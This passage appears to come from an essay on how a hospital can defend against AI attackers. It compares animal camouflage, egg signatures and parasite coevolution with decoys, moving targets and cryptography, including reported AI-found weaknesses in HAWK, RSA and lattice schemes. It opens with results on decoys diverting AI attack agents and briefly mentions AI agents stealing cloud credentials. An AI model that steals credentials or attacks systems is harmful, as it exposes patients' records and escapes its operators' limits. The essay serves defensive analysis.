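The live results seem to contradict the questionnaire in *Hacking the Hackers*, which found no significant evidence that decoys drew AI models away from real flaws. The results probably differ because falling for a decoy sets a model back only in a live attack. On a questionnaire, a model can mark both the decoy and the real flaw. In a live attack, it may need dozens of steps to exploit the flaw after noticing it, and every step on a decoy uses up part of a limited budget. With the router, touching a decoy once can cut the attacker off from the real application.

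If this is right, decoys should divert agents least when the real flaw takes few steps to exploit and the decoy leaves it within reach. AgentTrap fits that description, and its results were the closest to the questionnaire's. This is worrying for defenses like AgentSnare, because more capable agents need fewer steps to exploit any given flaw. A decoy that an agent can leave should therefore protect the hospital less as attackers improve. An agent that needs fewer steps also gives the router fewer chances to confirm an attack before the real exploit arrives.

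## What camouflage and escape in animals show

Many animals live alongside faster, stronger and sharper-eyed predators. In some species individuals differ in color, and in others they flee in unpredictable directions. Biologists have long suspected that this variety makes it harder for predators to learn what to expect. Since about 2000 they have tested the idea in controlled experiments, some of which followed prey over a hundred generations.

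### Why it helps to be rare

When a blue jay hunting on a tree trunk finds several moths of one kind in a row, it gets better at spotting that kind and worse at spotting others. Biologists call this temporary focus on the features of one prey type a search image. If most moths are gray, jays will mostly search for gray ones and tend to overlook a rare brown moth, even if brown matches the bark no better. The brown moths then leave more offspring, until they are common enough for jays to start looking for them. This is frequency-dependent selection, in which a type's chance of survival depends on how common it is.

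In *Visual Predators Select for Crypticity and Polymorphism in Virtual Prey*, Bond and Kamil (2002) tested whether this process can create variety as well as preserve it. Four hand-reared blue jays searched computer screens for digital moths, which were gray triangles about 6 mm high on a textured background. Half the screens had no moth. A jay that pecked a moth got a food pellet.

The jays hunted a population of 200 moths each day, and a program then bred the next generation. Moths the jays missed were 2.5 times as likely to become parents as the average moth they found. The program mixed the parents' genes and added occasional random mutations. Bond and Kamil ran this three times for 100 generations each, always starting from the same population of similar-looking moths.

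They also bred two kinds of comparison population without jays. In one, the program picked parents at random. In the other, moths that were harder to see had more offspring, regardless of how common their pattern was.

As the jays hunted the moths, the moths' average score for matching the background rose from 0.47 to 0.60, and their score for variety rose from 0.27 to 0.53. All three hunted populations ended up more varied than the comparison populations in which rarity didn't matter, and two of the three were also more varied than those bred at random. But the hunted moths were less well hidden on average than the moths in populations where rarity didn't matter. Bond and Kamil expected this, because a rare moth can survive with mediocre camouflage.

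The jays' mistakes suggest that search images were the cause. The jays found 92% of the most visible moths and 76% of the best hidden. They were much more likely to miss a well-hidden moth if it looked unlike the last one they had found. This made no significant difference for the more visible moths, so variety helped only moths that were already hard to see.

The jays also improved. Their accuracy stayed almost constant during each run, even though the moths became harder to see, and it rose from one run to the next. The moths were therefore no safer overall after a hundred generations of evolution, though the jays would presumably have found more of them if the moths hadn't changed.

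In an earlier experiment by the same team, one new type of moth was so well hidden that the jays rarely found it, and it drove every other type extinct. A population can therefore do better by losing its variety when one hiding pattern is good enough.

All of this happened on screens with four captive birds. Briolat, Hancock and Troscianko (2024) moved a similar experiment outdoors in *Adapting genetic algorithms for artificial evolution of visual patterns*. Wild crows, robins and other birds flipped over small patterned shells to get at food. Over 11 to 16 generations and 1,296 shells, the patterns came to match the gravel somewhat better, but the changes were fairly small.

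### Whether variety protects the group

A rare moth's advantage doesn't necessarily make its population safer, because a jay that misses the brown moth may eat a gray one instead. Karpestam, Merilaita and Forsman (2016) tested whole groups in *Colour Polymorphism Protects Prey Individuals and Populations Against Predation*, with people as the predators. Seventy volunteers searched photographs of natural ground, each containing 12 grasshoppers. Every volunteer saw four groups, with one, two, three or four color types.

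The volunteers found 70% of the grasshoppers, and in 14% of the groups they found all 12, which counted as extinction. Groups with more color types lost fewer members and went extinct less often. Most of the benefit came from adding the second type. Karpestam and colleagues suggest that this is because searchers divide limited attention among the types. Going from one type to two cuts each type's share from 100% to 50%, while going from three to four cuts it only from 33% to 25%.

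If each grasshopper had an independent 70% chance of being found, volunteers would have found all 12 in about 1.4% of groups. The actual rate was ten times higher, probably because some volunteers searched much better than others and some pictures were easier. Because members of a group tend to survive or die together, an average survival rate can make extinction look much less likely than it is.

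Of the five color types in the study, only striped grasshoppers were significantly harder to find in mixed groups. Types with worse camouflage tended to benefit more from mixing, which seems to conflict with the jay experiment, where looking unusual helped only well-hidden moths. However, five types are too few to settle the question.

Karpestam and colleagues describe an earlier field experiment with a different result, in which wild birds attacked groups of colored pastry baits. Groups with four colors survived less well than all-green groups and slightly, but not significantly, better than all-brown, all-yellow or all-red ones. Karpestam and colleagues think variety may help less when prey are easy to see, as the baits were.

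In that experiment, mixing colors was at best a hedge against being the wrong color, but a hedge can be valuable because the best color depends on the background. In *Avian vision models and field experiments determine the survival value*, Walton and Stevens (2018) found that model peppered moths of the pale form survived 21% better than dark ones in unpolluted woodland. In woods blackened by soot, the dark form had the advantage.

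The patterns of real animals can also disrupt search images. *Variable crab camouflage patterns defeat search image formation* (Troscianko, Nokelainen and colleagues, 2021) used an online game in which players looked for one shore crab at a time in photographs of natural backgrounds. The game recorded 1,751 plays and 40,354 captures. Players saw the same crab several times in a row before the game switched to a new one. They took 13% longer after a switch to a different crab of the same general type, and 28% longer after a switch to a different type.

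Good camouflage again made variety more useful. Players took 60% longer to find a well-matched crab if it was new to them, but a poorly matched crab was no harder to find when new. Surprisingly, how different two types looked didn't predict how hard it was to switch between them. Players found it hard to switch to pale crabs, and to crabs whose markings broke up their outline, no matter which type came before.

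Outline-breaking patterns also seem to stop searchers from improving. In *Camouflage strategies interfere differently with observer search images* (Troscianko, Skelhorn and Stevens, 2018), 360 people looked for artificial prey on a touchscreen. They generally got faster with practice, but not when they switched to a run of prey with these patterns.

The delays in the crab game were mostly under a second. Troscianko, Nokelainen and colleagues argue that this is long enough to matter, because a bird that sees nothing at first glance will usually move on. The protection therefore depends partly on the predator having somewhere else to look.

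### Eggs that are hard to forge

Some birds use variety to recognize their own eggs rather than to hide. Cuckoos and African cuckoo finches lay their eggs in other birds' nests and leave the hosts to raise the chicks. Hosts reject the foreign eggs they spot, so many of these parasites have evolved eggs that look like their hosts'. In response, many hosts have evolved egg signatures, in which each female lays eggs with her own combination of color and markings. A parasite's egg that matches one female's eggs then looks wrong in another's nest. These parasites don't seem to choose nests where the eggs match their own, so the more the hosts' eggs vary from female to female, the more parasite eggs are rejected.

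Caves, Stevens and colleagues (2015), in *Hosts of avian brood parasites have evolved egg signatures*, measured this variety as entropy. Suppose eggs are blue or white, with large or small spots. If blue eggs always have large spots and white eggs small ones, there are only two kinds of egg, and the signature carries at most one bit. If color and spot size vary independently, there are four kinds and up to two bits, although neither trait varies any more than before. With nine such traits, independence would give 512 kinds of egg instead of two.

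Real traits vary continuously, so Caves and colleagues used a version of entropy for continuous measurements. If the traits follow a normal distribution, it splits into parts:

entropy = constant + sum of log σᵢ + ½ log det R

Here σᵢ is how widely trait i varies between females, and R is the table of correlations between traits. The last term is zero when the traits are uncorrelated and more negative the more correlated they are. For two traits with correlation r, det R is 1 − r², so a correlation of 0.9 removes about 1.2 bits.

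Caves and colleagues examined eggs from 22 species of warblers and weavers in southern Zambia, 12 with parasites there and 10 without. They measured nine traits of brightness, color and pattern as a bird would see them. The eggs of parasitized species had significantly higher entropy, by 1.04 on the study's scale. Of that 1.04, 0.63 came from wider variation in single traits and 0.40 from weaker correlation between traits.

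Caves and colleagues conclude that weaker correlation between traits was the main cause. The finding of weaker correlation is more reliable because it held in every version of the analysis, while the result for single traits was significant only in the main one. But wider variation in single traits accounted for more of the estimated difference, so both probably matter.

A comparison between species can't prove that parasites caused the variety, but village weavers provide supporting evidence. Two populations that no longer faced parasites lost much of the variability in their eggs within 200 years.

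The owner of a signature must also be able to recognize it. *Hosts elevate either within-clutch consistency or between-clutch distinctiveness*, a 2021 follow-up by Caves, Dixit and colleagues, reports that hosts either make the eggs in one clutch more alike or make different females' clutches more distinct, either of which makes a foreign egg easier to spot.

### Fleeing at random

Many animals vary the direction in which they flee, and the usual explanation is that predators then can't predict where to aim. *Responsive robotic prey reveal how predators adapt to predictability in escape tactics* (Szopa-Comley and Ioannou, 2022) tested this on blue acara cichlids, small fish that chase their prey. A robot under the tank used magnets to move an artificial prey, which fled when a fish came within 27 cm. Each fish hunted it 20 times. For some fish, the prey always fled at the same angle to the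 fish's approach, and for the others, the angle was random each time.

Prey that fled unpredictably took no longer to catch than prey that fled predictably. Fish that met predictable prey learned to approach faster when the prey was going to flee directly away from them, an escape that led to a longer chase. Fish that met unpredictable prey could not anticipate the escape, so they approached at an intermediate speed every time and compensated by accelerating harder when the prey fled at a sharp angle.

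This result may not apply to all prey. The robotic prey swam fairly slowly, in a straight line after its first turn, and had nowhere to hide. Accelerating harder may also use up a fish's energy, which could matter in longer chases. Szopa-Comley and Ioannou think random escape may work better against ambush predators, which usually can't correct their course once they strike. They also cite experiments in which people aimed less accurately at virtual prey that kept making sudden, unpredictable turns.

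An experiment with people playing both predator and prey suggests that prey also benefit from reacting to their opponent, and lose that benefit if they flee at random without regard to where the predator is. In *Behavioral anatomy of a hunt* (Sandhu, Gulrez and Mansell, 2020), one person in each of 20 pairs chased the other's marker across a board, with both moving at the same speed, set by a metronome. The person playing the prey followed a predictable, partly random or fully random path, or chose each move freely. Prey who chose freely kept the greatest average distance from their pursuers. The assigned paths couldn't respond to the pursuer, so this wasn't a test of randomness alone.

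### How predators get around camouflage

Predators can find camouflaged prey by using a sense that the camouflage doesn't fool. *Finding a signal hidden among noise* (Galloway, Green and colleagues, 2020) reviews this and other alternatives to looking harder for a hidden shape. Some animals match their background in visible light but not in ultraviolet, which many predators can see. Sharks and their relatives can detect the weak electrical signals of prey such as flatfish, however well the prey's skin matches the seabed.

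Predators can also defeat camouflage by making prey move, because movement generally ruins it. The painted redstart, a small American bird, pivots and spreads its boldly patterned wings and tail to startle insects into flight, so it doesn't need to know where they are hiding or what they look like. According to the review, 81% of camouflaged prey fled from this display, a slightly smaller share than for prey with other defenses.

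Predators can also change the conditions in which they search. Many animals have dark backs and pale bellies, which cancel out the shading that would otherwise reveal their shape. This coloring works best in particular light and from particular angles, so a bird might defeat it by hunting at another time of day or looking from below. Galloway and colleagues caution that much of this is inferred from how camouflage works, since few experiments have tested predators' methods directly. They expect learned methods to be more varied than physical ones, because behavior can change much faster than eyes can evolve.

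### Slow hosts and fast parasites

Parasites are even harder to keep up with, because bacteria and viruses can go through many generations in one host's lifetime. A parasite that adapts to the most common kind of host spreads until that kind becomes rare. Another kind then becomes common, and the cycle repeats. Biologists call this the Red Queen hypothesis. National Geographic's *Why is there sex?* traces the name to the Lewis Carroll character who has to keep running just to stay in the same place.

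The hypothesis might explain why so many species reproduce sexually even though it slows population growth. Males don't bear young, so a population of asexual females can grow twice as fast, as *Sex, death, and the red queen* points out. But offspring with only one parent closely resemble it, so a parasite adapted to the parent can infect them all. Outcrossing, or mating with another individual, shuffles the genes and gives the parasite a new target in each generation.

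Morran and colleagues (2011) tested this in *Running with the Red Queen* using the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which can either fertilize itself or mate with a male (outcross). They exposed populations to a deadly bacterium that could evolve along with the worms. Populations that could do either came to outcross significantly more. Populations that could only self-fertilize quickly went extinct (after about 20 generations, according to the blog post *the red queen sex and nematode worms*), while outcrossing populations survived.

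The effect depended on the bacterium's evolution. When the researchers kept the bacterium from coevolving, outcrossing rose at first but then fell back to about 20%, the same as in worms never exposed to it. Once the worms had adapted to an unchanging bacterium, the benefits of mixing their genes apparently no longer outweighed the drawbacks.

Later experiments found limits to this effect. Parrish, Penley and Morran (2016), in *The Integral Role of Genetic Variation in the Evolution of Outcrossing*, found that the bacterium increased outcrossing in genetically varied worms but not in inbred ones, which had little genetic variation to shuffle. *High parasite virulence necessary for the maintenance of host outcrossing* (Slowinski, Cho and colleagues, 2023) concluded that only very harmful parasites maintain outcrossing. Masri, Schulte and colleagues (2013) reported in *Sex differences in host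 defence interfere with parasite-mediated selection for outcrossing* that a different bacterium made outcrossing males less common because the infection hurt males more.

Bacteria have a similar problem with the viruses that infect them. Many carry an immune system called CRISPR-Cas, which stores short pieces of viral DNA, called spacers, and attacks any DNA that matches one. A virus can escape a single spacer by changing one letter of the matching DNA. Van Houte, Ekroth and colleagues (2016) showed in *The diversity-generating benefits of a prokaryotic adaptive immune system* that when the bacteria in a population carried many different spacers, the viruses could no longer evolve past the defense this way and rapidly went extinct.

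For example, suppose a population has 20 equally common kinds of bacteria, each with a different spacer, and a mutation lets a virus escape one of the spacers. Each infected cell releases 10 new viruses, and each of these enters one cell at random. Only one cell in 20 is vulnerable, so the 10 viruses infect half a cell on average and the outbreak dies out. If all the bacteria had the spacer that the virus escapes, all 10 would infect a cell. To spread in the mixed population, the virus would have to escape several spacers. If one virus in a million has the right mutation for a given spacer, only one in a trillion has the right mutations for two.

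This defense also has drawbacks. It can mistakenly attack the cell's own DNA, and it blocks useful genes from other bacteria along with viruses. *CRISPR*, a review of the system's evolution, notes that bacteria often lose the system and that only about 30% of sequenced bacterial genomes have it.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Most of these defenses protect populations, which can lose many members and recover. The grasshopper groups that went extinct least often still lost many members. A single hospital can't survive this way if its only patient database is stolen.

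Suppose each version of a program has an independent 10% chance of containing a flaw that an attacker can exploit. If ten hospitals all run the same version, there is a 10% chance that all ten are breached. If each runs a different version, the average number of breaches is still one, but the chance that all ten are breached is one in ten billion. A health ministry should therefore want its hospitals to run different versions. Forrest and colleagues argued for such variety in computers generally in 1997.

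The same arithmetic can favor uniformity within one hospital. If it has ten servers, any of which can reach the patient records, running the same version on all of them gives a 10% chance of a breach. Running ten different versions raises this to 65%, because the attacker needs only one to be vulnerable. Variety inside one organization helps when an attack must succeed against several versions at once, as in the design that runs two copies of a program and compares them.

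Predators also have different incentives from many attackers. A predator that fails loses a meal, while prey that fails loses its life, which biologists call the life-dinner principle. Prey are therefore under more pressure to hide well than predators are to find them, and Galloway and colleagues add that a hungry predator can often switch to easier prey. A criminal who would rob any hospital may also switch to an easier target, but a spy who wants one patient's records won't. The pressure may even be reversed in computing, since an attacker can work full-time on breaking in while a hospital spends most of its effort on treating patients.

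An AI attacker may keep searching where the bird would glance at a rock pool and fly off, because its operator can leave one agent on a network while sending copies to other hospitals. An attacker facing a defender who shuffles network addresses is more like the cichlids, which couldn't predict where the prey would go but reacted fast enough to catch it anyway. A fast scanner can similarly find a moved server within about a minute.

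Search images also limit AI attackers less than they limit jays. A jay has to build its search image through its own encounters, and while it looks for one type of prey, it tends to miss others. Cordeiro and colleagues' models needed only a written explanation of the signs, which any other agent can read too. Rarity therefore protects a decoy much less once someone has published a description of it.

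An AI attacker can also learn during an attack. A virus changes at random, and only the changes that happen to work spread, so needing two changes at once is much harder for it than needing one. An AI agent can read an error message, work out why its exploit failed and change several things together. The virus's one-in-a-trillion odds are therefore a poor basis for estimating how long two different defenses would delay an attacker that can chain several flaws together, as Mythos Preview did.

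Outcrossing didn't help the inbred worms because they had little genetic variation to recombine. Defenders already have a similar problem when they rotate among malware detectors trained on the same files, which fails for much the same reason. Before switching between versions of its defense, a defender should check that they differ in ways that matter to the attack.

Egg signatures come closest to a secret key, since they have measurable entropy and the host checks each egg against its own eggs. But any cuckoo finch that looks into the nest can see the signature, and the host is safe only because the finch can't then lay an egg to match. An AI agent that reads a password can use it within seconds, so a hospital needs secrets that an attacker can't read or work out from what it does read.

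## Cost gaps that rest on mathematics

Encryption can give the hospital secrets like these. An AI attacker can copy an encrypted backup of the patient database, read the cipher's full specification and still learn almost nothing about the patients unless it gets the key. This is the strongest known case of a weak defender holding off a much stronger attacker, but nearly every form of encryption depends on an unproven mathematical assumption.

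### What one more bit costs

If a cipher has no weakness, an attacker's best option is to try keys. A 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values, and the attacker has to try half of them on average, or about 1.7 × 10^38. At 10^18 guesses a second, that takes about 5.4 trillion years. An attacker a million times faster would still need about 5.4 million years. Since a million is about 2^20, adding 20 bits to the key, for a total of 148, would cancel the extra speed.

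In practice, the hospital would use a 256-bit key from the start. AES, the most widely used cipher of this kind, scrambles each block of data 10 times with a 128-bit key and 14 times with a 256-bit key. The longer key means about 40% more computing for the hospital, but it makes the attacker's search 2^128 times as long. A program's memory layout is also a secret, but it has 28 bits or fewer, which is short enough for an attacker to search.

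Faster computers help the defender here. If everyone's computers double in speed, the attacker can search for a secret only one bit longer in the same time, while the hospital can lengthen the secret by many bits.

### When the attacker finds a shortcut

This arithmetic assumes that the attacker has to search. A mathematical flaw can remove much of that work, as happened recently with HAWK, a method for signing digital messages. Its designers built it to resist quantum computers, and NIST, the US standards agency, was considering it as a standard. According to *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026), HAWK had survived two years of expert review when Claude Mythos Preview, working largely on its own for about 60 hours, found a hidden symmetry in its mathematics. For the smallest test version, this cut the work of recovering a key from about 2^64 operations to 2^38, which takes a few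 hours on one server. HAWK's designers confirmed the finding and withdrew the scheme.

An attacker without the shortcut would need a computer 67 million times faster to gain the same 26 bits. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) notes that the finding did not affect any production system.

The damage a shortcut does depends on how its benefit grows with key length. Suppose the hospital wants any attacker to need 2^128 operations.

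| What the attacker gains | Key length the hospital then needs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 128 bits |
| A method 1,000 times faster than search | 138 bits |
| Hardware a million times faster | 148 bits |
| A method that takes only the square root of the search | 256 bits |
| A method that takes n³ operations for an n-bit key | 7 trillion bits |

The hospital can counter all of these except the last by using a longer key. The last would require a key of 7 trillion bits, which would nearly fill a one-terabyte drive, so the hospital would have to change ciphers instead.

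### An attacker who finds every algorithm

Pavlovic (2011), in *Gaming security by obscurity*, pointed out that cryptographers, oddly, assume an attacker with limited computing power but unlimited skill at programming. In the 1940s Claude Shannon looked for ciphers that would resist unlimited computing power. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman assumed instead that real attackers can do only a feasible amount of computation, and modern cryptography grew from that assumption. But cryptographers still assume that if a feasible method of breaking a system exists, the attacker will find it.

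Kerckhoffs's principle assumes that attackers know how a system works and lack only its secret key. Real attackers have limited skill too, and Pavlovic suggested that defenders could take advantage of this by studying attackers' methods and obscuring their own. AI makes obscurity less attractive, because protection that depends on attackers failing to work something out gets weaker as they get better at it. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (2026) also found, using a game-theoretic model, that hiding how a system works is generally worse for security than inviting scrutiny.

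Cryptographers' definitions of security already assume an attacker who can find every algorithm, so in theory faster discovery of algorithms changes nothing. But a typical security proof shows that anyone who broke the system could also solve some problem believed to be hard. The evidence for that belief is mostly that many able people have tried to solve the problem and failed, and those failures count for less once an AI that is better at finding algorithms starts looking. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity, reprints a two-year-old draft that lists such failures first among the reasons for believing several famous conjectures. The draft adds that this "is not mathematical evidence but it is worth noting".

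In Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Fortnow wrote that nobody could be completely confident in the strongest complexity assumptions, but that computer scientists probably wouldn't disprove them soon. One of Fortnow's examples was the strong exponential-time hypothesis, which AI disproved ten years later.

### The hypothesis that fell in October

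The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) concerns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT, which has n true-or-false variables and a list of conditions. Each condition gives a value for each of three variables, and at least one of the three must match. Trying every combination takes up to 2^n checks. ETH, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, held that every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c above zero. Cook (2026) notes in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* that this refers to the worst case, meaning the hardest puzzles of each size.

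In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that ETH is false, along with a version in the proof-checking language Lean. Anthropic then released its own proof. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm solves 3-SAT in this many steps, leaving out a much smaller factor:

2^(O(n log log n / √log n))

The exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n, which is enough to refute ETH, but only very slowly. If the constant hidden in the O is 1 and the logarithms are in base 2, the exponent doesn't drop to half of n until n reaches 2^256 variables. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every combination on any puzzle with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer could store a larger puzzle, so the algorithm doesn't speed up an attack on any real key.

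The result matters much more to theorists. They had used ETH to argue that many other problems are hard, and those arguments have now lost their premise. The ciphers that protect ordinary data don't depend on ETH, which was about the hardest cases as puzzles grow without limit. They need a particular problem to be hard for nearly every random key of a fixed size. The result has had some effect on cryptography, though. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers who review such incidents, mentions new attacks that build on it to solve problems about structured lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. These attacks are slightly faster than exponential, at least in theory.

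Whether P equals NP is an open question. P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows as a fixed power of the input's size. NP contains those for which it can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. If the two were equal, an attacker who could recognize the right key could also find it in polynomial time, as in the last row of the table, though the power might be too large for this to be practical. The new 3-SAT algorithm is far slower than polynomial time.

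### Old RSA keys

RSA is a public-key method, so anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the matching private key can read it. The public key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who can factor that product can work out the private key. The best known factoring methods are far faster than trying every possible factor, so an RSA key needs at least 2,048 bits, while an AES key needs only 128.

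In November, Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, found cheaper ways to forge signatures made with 1,024-bit RSA keys and to factor the keys themselves. In *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, Kovacs (2026) calls these keys legacy technology and reports that keys of 2,048 bits and more remain secure. The hospital should replace any old scanner or door lock that still depends on a 1,024-bit key.

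In September Stephen Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to graphics processors (GPUs), and factored an 896-bit challenge number in ten days. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) puts the work at about 30 GPU-years. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that this was the second factoring record in 16 days. The usual formula for the running time of the best known method implies that, compared with the 896-bit number, a 1,024-bit number takes roughly 30 times as much work, or about 900 GPU-years, and a 2,048-bit number takes about 35 billion times as much. A million GPUs would need around a million years to factor the 2,048-bit number. Only a much better algorithm or a large quantum computer would change that conclusion.

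### The weaknesses announced in December

On December 2, three US government offices, ONCD, NSA, and CISA, announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that each had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics rather than in anyone's software, but did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. The companies and the government see no immediate threat. The companies also said the findings don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. They plan to finish moving their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, years earlier than previously planned.

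Others have tried to guess which algorithms are involved. The government offices and the companies all recommend post-quantum methods, which mainly replace public-key encryption and signatures, so the weaknesses are probably in the current versions of those. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects more specific guesses. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, inferred from the NSA's guidance that the discovery may be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. The security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a source that someone had broken one such curve, P-256, though cryptographers call a system broken long before an attack on it is practical. Nobody with direct knowledge has confirmed either account.

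The announcement shows that at least one problem that many people rely on is easier than cryptographers had publicly known, though not that anyone can read the hospital's traffic today. Without more details, outsiders can't tell whether longer keys would fix the weakness, since that depends on which row of the table the shortcut belongs in. Replacing the hospital's keys with new ones of the same length wouldn't help, because a new key for the same algorithm would have the same weakness. The hospital has to be able to replace the algorithm itself, an ability that Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, treats as the real measure of readiness.

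Waiting also puts today's files at risk because, as Eisele explains, someone who saves an encrypted file now can read it if they obtain the private key years later. Patient records stay sensitive for decades, so the hospital should first move the connections that carry them.

AI has put the newer standards under attack too. On November 30, Anthropic published quantum algorithms for problems on structured lattices, the kind of mathematics behind several of NIST's post-quantum standards. CIRG estimates that even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of two of these standards. The speedup appears only as one parameter, n, grows, and those standards keep n fixed at 256. NIST (2026) assessed Anthropic's results and remains confident in its standards. But CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack soon, and recommends combining two schemes based on different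 mathematics, so that an attacker has to break both.

Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advised organizations that already use the lattice standards to keep using them for now, because a mistake in a rushed change is more likely to expose their data.

### Secrecy without a hardness assumption

A few methods would stay secure whatever algorithm attackers discovered. The best known is the one-time pad, which combines a message with a random key of the same length. For example, the hospital can encrypt the PIN 7294 with the pad 3851 by adding the digits in each position and keeping only the last digit of each sum, which gives 0045. An attacker who sees 0045 learns nothing about the PIN, because for every possible PIN, exactly one pad produces 0045. For 1234, that pad is 9811. An attacker with unlimited computing power could list all 10,000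 possible PINs but would still have no reason to prefer one.

Shannon proved that perfect secrecy of this kind requires a key at least as long as the message. A 10-terabyte archive therefore needs a 10-terabyte pad, which the hospital has to guard as carefully as the archive itself. It can use each pad only once, because an attacker who has two messages encrypted with the same pad can subtract one from the other, which cancels the pad and leaves the difference between the original messages. The pad also doesn't prevent tampering, since adding 1 to the first encrypted digit adds 1 to the first digit of the PIN. One-time pads suit short, vital messages between people who can exchange keys in person.

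Secret sharing, which Adi Shamir and George Blakley invented independently in 1979, is more useful to a hospital. It splits a secret into shares so that any group of a chosen size can recover it, while a smaller group learns nothing about it. Suppose the secret is 7 and all arithmetic wraps around at 11, as on a clock with 11 hours. The hospital picks a random slope, say 4, and draws the line 7 + 4x. The shares are the line's heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 0, 4 and 8. Any two shares determine the line, and its height at x = 0 is the secret. One share is consistent with every possible secret, because for each secret there is a slope that produces that share.

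If the hospital splits its backup key this way among three servers, an attacker has to break into two of them. The hospital can also re-randomize the shares each night by adding a new random line that equals zero at x = 0, which leaves the secret unchanged. With this moving target defense, a share stolen on Monday can't be combined with one stolen on Tuesday, however clever the attacker is.

The weak points are in the servers. An attacker who needs three hours per server can still steal two shares in one night, and if all three servers run the same software, one flaw may give access to them all. The machine that reassembles the key also briefly holds the whole secret.

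### Decoys inside a cipher

People often protect files with a password, which may have only 20 or 30 bits of entropy. An attacker who copies the file can try millions of passwords without touching the defender's network again, and can recognize the right one because every wrong password produces gibberish.

Honey encryption, which Ari Juels and Thomas Ristenpart proposed in 2014, removes that clue by making wrong passwords produce believable false messages. Suppose 45% of a hospital's patients have blood type O, 40% A, 11% B and 4% AB. The hospital assigns the numbers 0–44 to O, 45–84 to A, 85–95 to B and 96–99 to AB. To encrypt type B, it picks a random number from 85 to 95 and scrambles it using the password. A wrong password unscrambles this to what is effectively a random number from 0 to 99, so every wrong guess gives the attacker a plausible blood type, and the types appear with their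 usual frequencies.

More computing power doesn't help an attacker tell the file's real contents from false ones, but outside knowledge does. Suppose the file contains a credit card number and the attacker knows its last four digits. About one false number in 10,000 will match, so a million wrong passwords leave only about 100 candidates. The attacker then has to try those cards, and each false one it tries can raise an alarm, like any other honeytoken.

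The false messages also have to be as convincing as any other decoy. If the hospital had given each blood type 25 numbers, an attacker who decrypted a thousand patients' records with one wrong password would see about 250 people with type AB instead of about 40, and could reject that password. Whole medical records are much harder to imitate, since a wrong password might produce a record that lists a man as pregnant. An AI attacker with more medical knowledge than was built into the hospital's encoder would notice such mistakes. Honey encryption therefore works best for data with simple, known statistics, such as card numbers.

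### Going around the cipher

An attacker rarely needs to break a cipher to get the data. The hospital's database program has to decrypt a record before a nurse can read it, so an intruder who takes over the program can read it too. An intruder can also steal the key, as the agents at Hugging Face stole cloud credentials, and avoid having to search 2^128 possibilities.

The cost gap is therefore most useful for data that no running program needs to read, such as backups whose key the hospital keeps on a separate offline device. On live systems, an attacker that is better at finding flaws keeps most of its advantage.

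### What would show that the gap will last

The best evidence would be a proof that breaking a particular cipher takes at least a certain amount of work, but very few strong results of this kind exist. In 2016 Fortnow wrote that computer scientists lacked the tools to prove strong limits without assumptions. AI may also help find such proofs. According to Eisele, Anthropic reported in November that a research version of Claude had proved that the classes VP and VNP are different. These are the counterparts of P and NP for calculations with polynomials, so proving them different means proving that some of these calculations are hard.

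It still doesn't settle P versus NP, and even a proof that P and NP differ wouldn't guarantee that a hospital's cryptographic keys are secure. Such a proof would show that some problems have hard cases as the inputs grow, but the hospital needs almost every key of one fixed length to be hard to find. The refutation of ETH did not compromise real keys, for much the same reason.

Until there are better proofs, users have to rely on standards' record of surviving serious attempts to break them. HAWK's two years of human review turned out to be weak evidence. AES has done better so far, and the full cipher has not been broken. Mythos Preview sped up an existing attack on a version of AES-128 with seven rounds instead of ten, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. Human Progress' *AI model finds new flaws in weakened encryption*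 puts the speedup at 200 to 1,000 times, which is equivalent to eight to ten bits.

Matthew Green, a cryptographer quoted by Willison (2026), thinks AI has become good at this work at an ideal time, because the world is choosing new standards anyway. In the best case, cryptographers will gain confidence in the problems that survive, though Green allows that AI might undermine all of them. He explains in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that anyone can test a complete break by running the code and seeing whether it recovers keys. A subtler speedup can be harder to check, because experts may have to confirm that even a computer-verified proof states the right theorem.

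A record of surviving attacks is informative only if people publish the attacks that failed. If a lab reported that it had spent $10 million attacking AES with its best model and found nothing, the hospital would have a much better reason to trust AES than if nobody had reported an attack. CIRG has asked AI companies for this kind of information, including what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each. It may be hard to get. According to Soghoian, Reuters reported on December 6 that the NSA had shut down the companies' AI cryptography research and proposed rules for any future work, including security clearances and a first look at the findings.

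## Cost gaps that rest on decoys and puzzles

Decoys and computational puzzles usually increase an attacker's work by a fixed amount or a fixed factor. Adding a decoy to a network gives the attacker only one more machine to check, rather than doubling the search as an extra bit in a cryptographic key does. The added work can still be enough against an attacker with little to gain.

### When an attack stops paying

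An attacker who cares only about money will stop when the expected cost per success exceeds the value of a success. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, one success takes 1/p attempts on average, so the condition for deterrence is:

c / p > V

where V is what a success is worth to the attacker.

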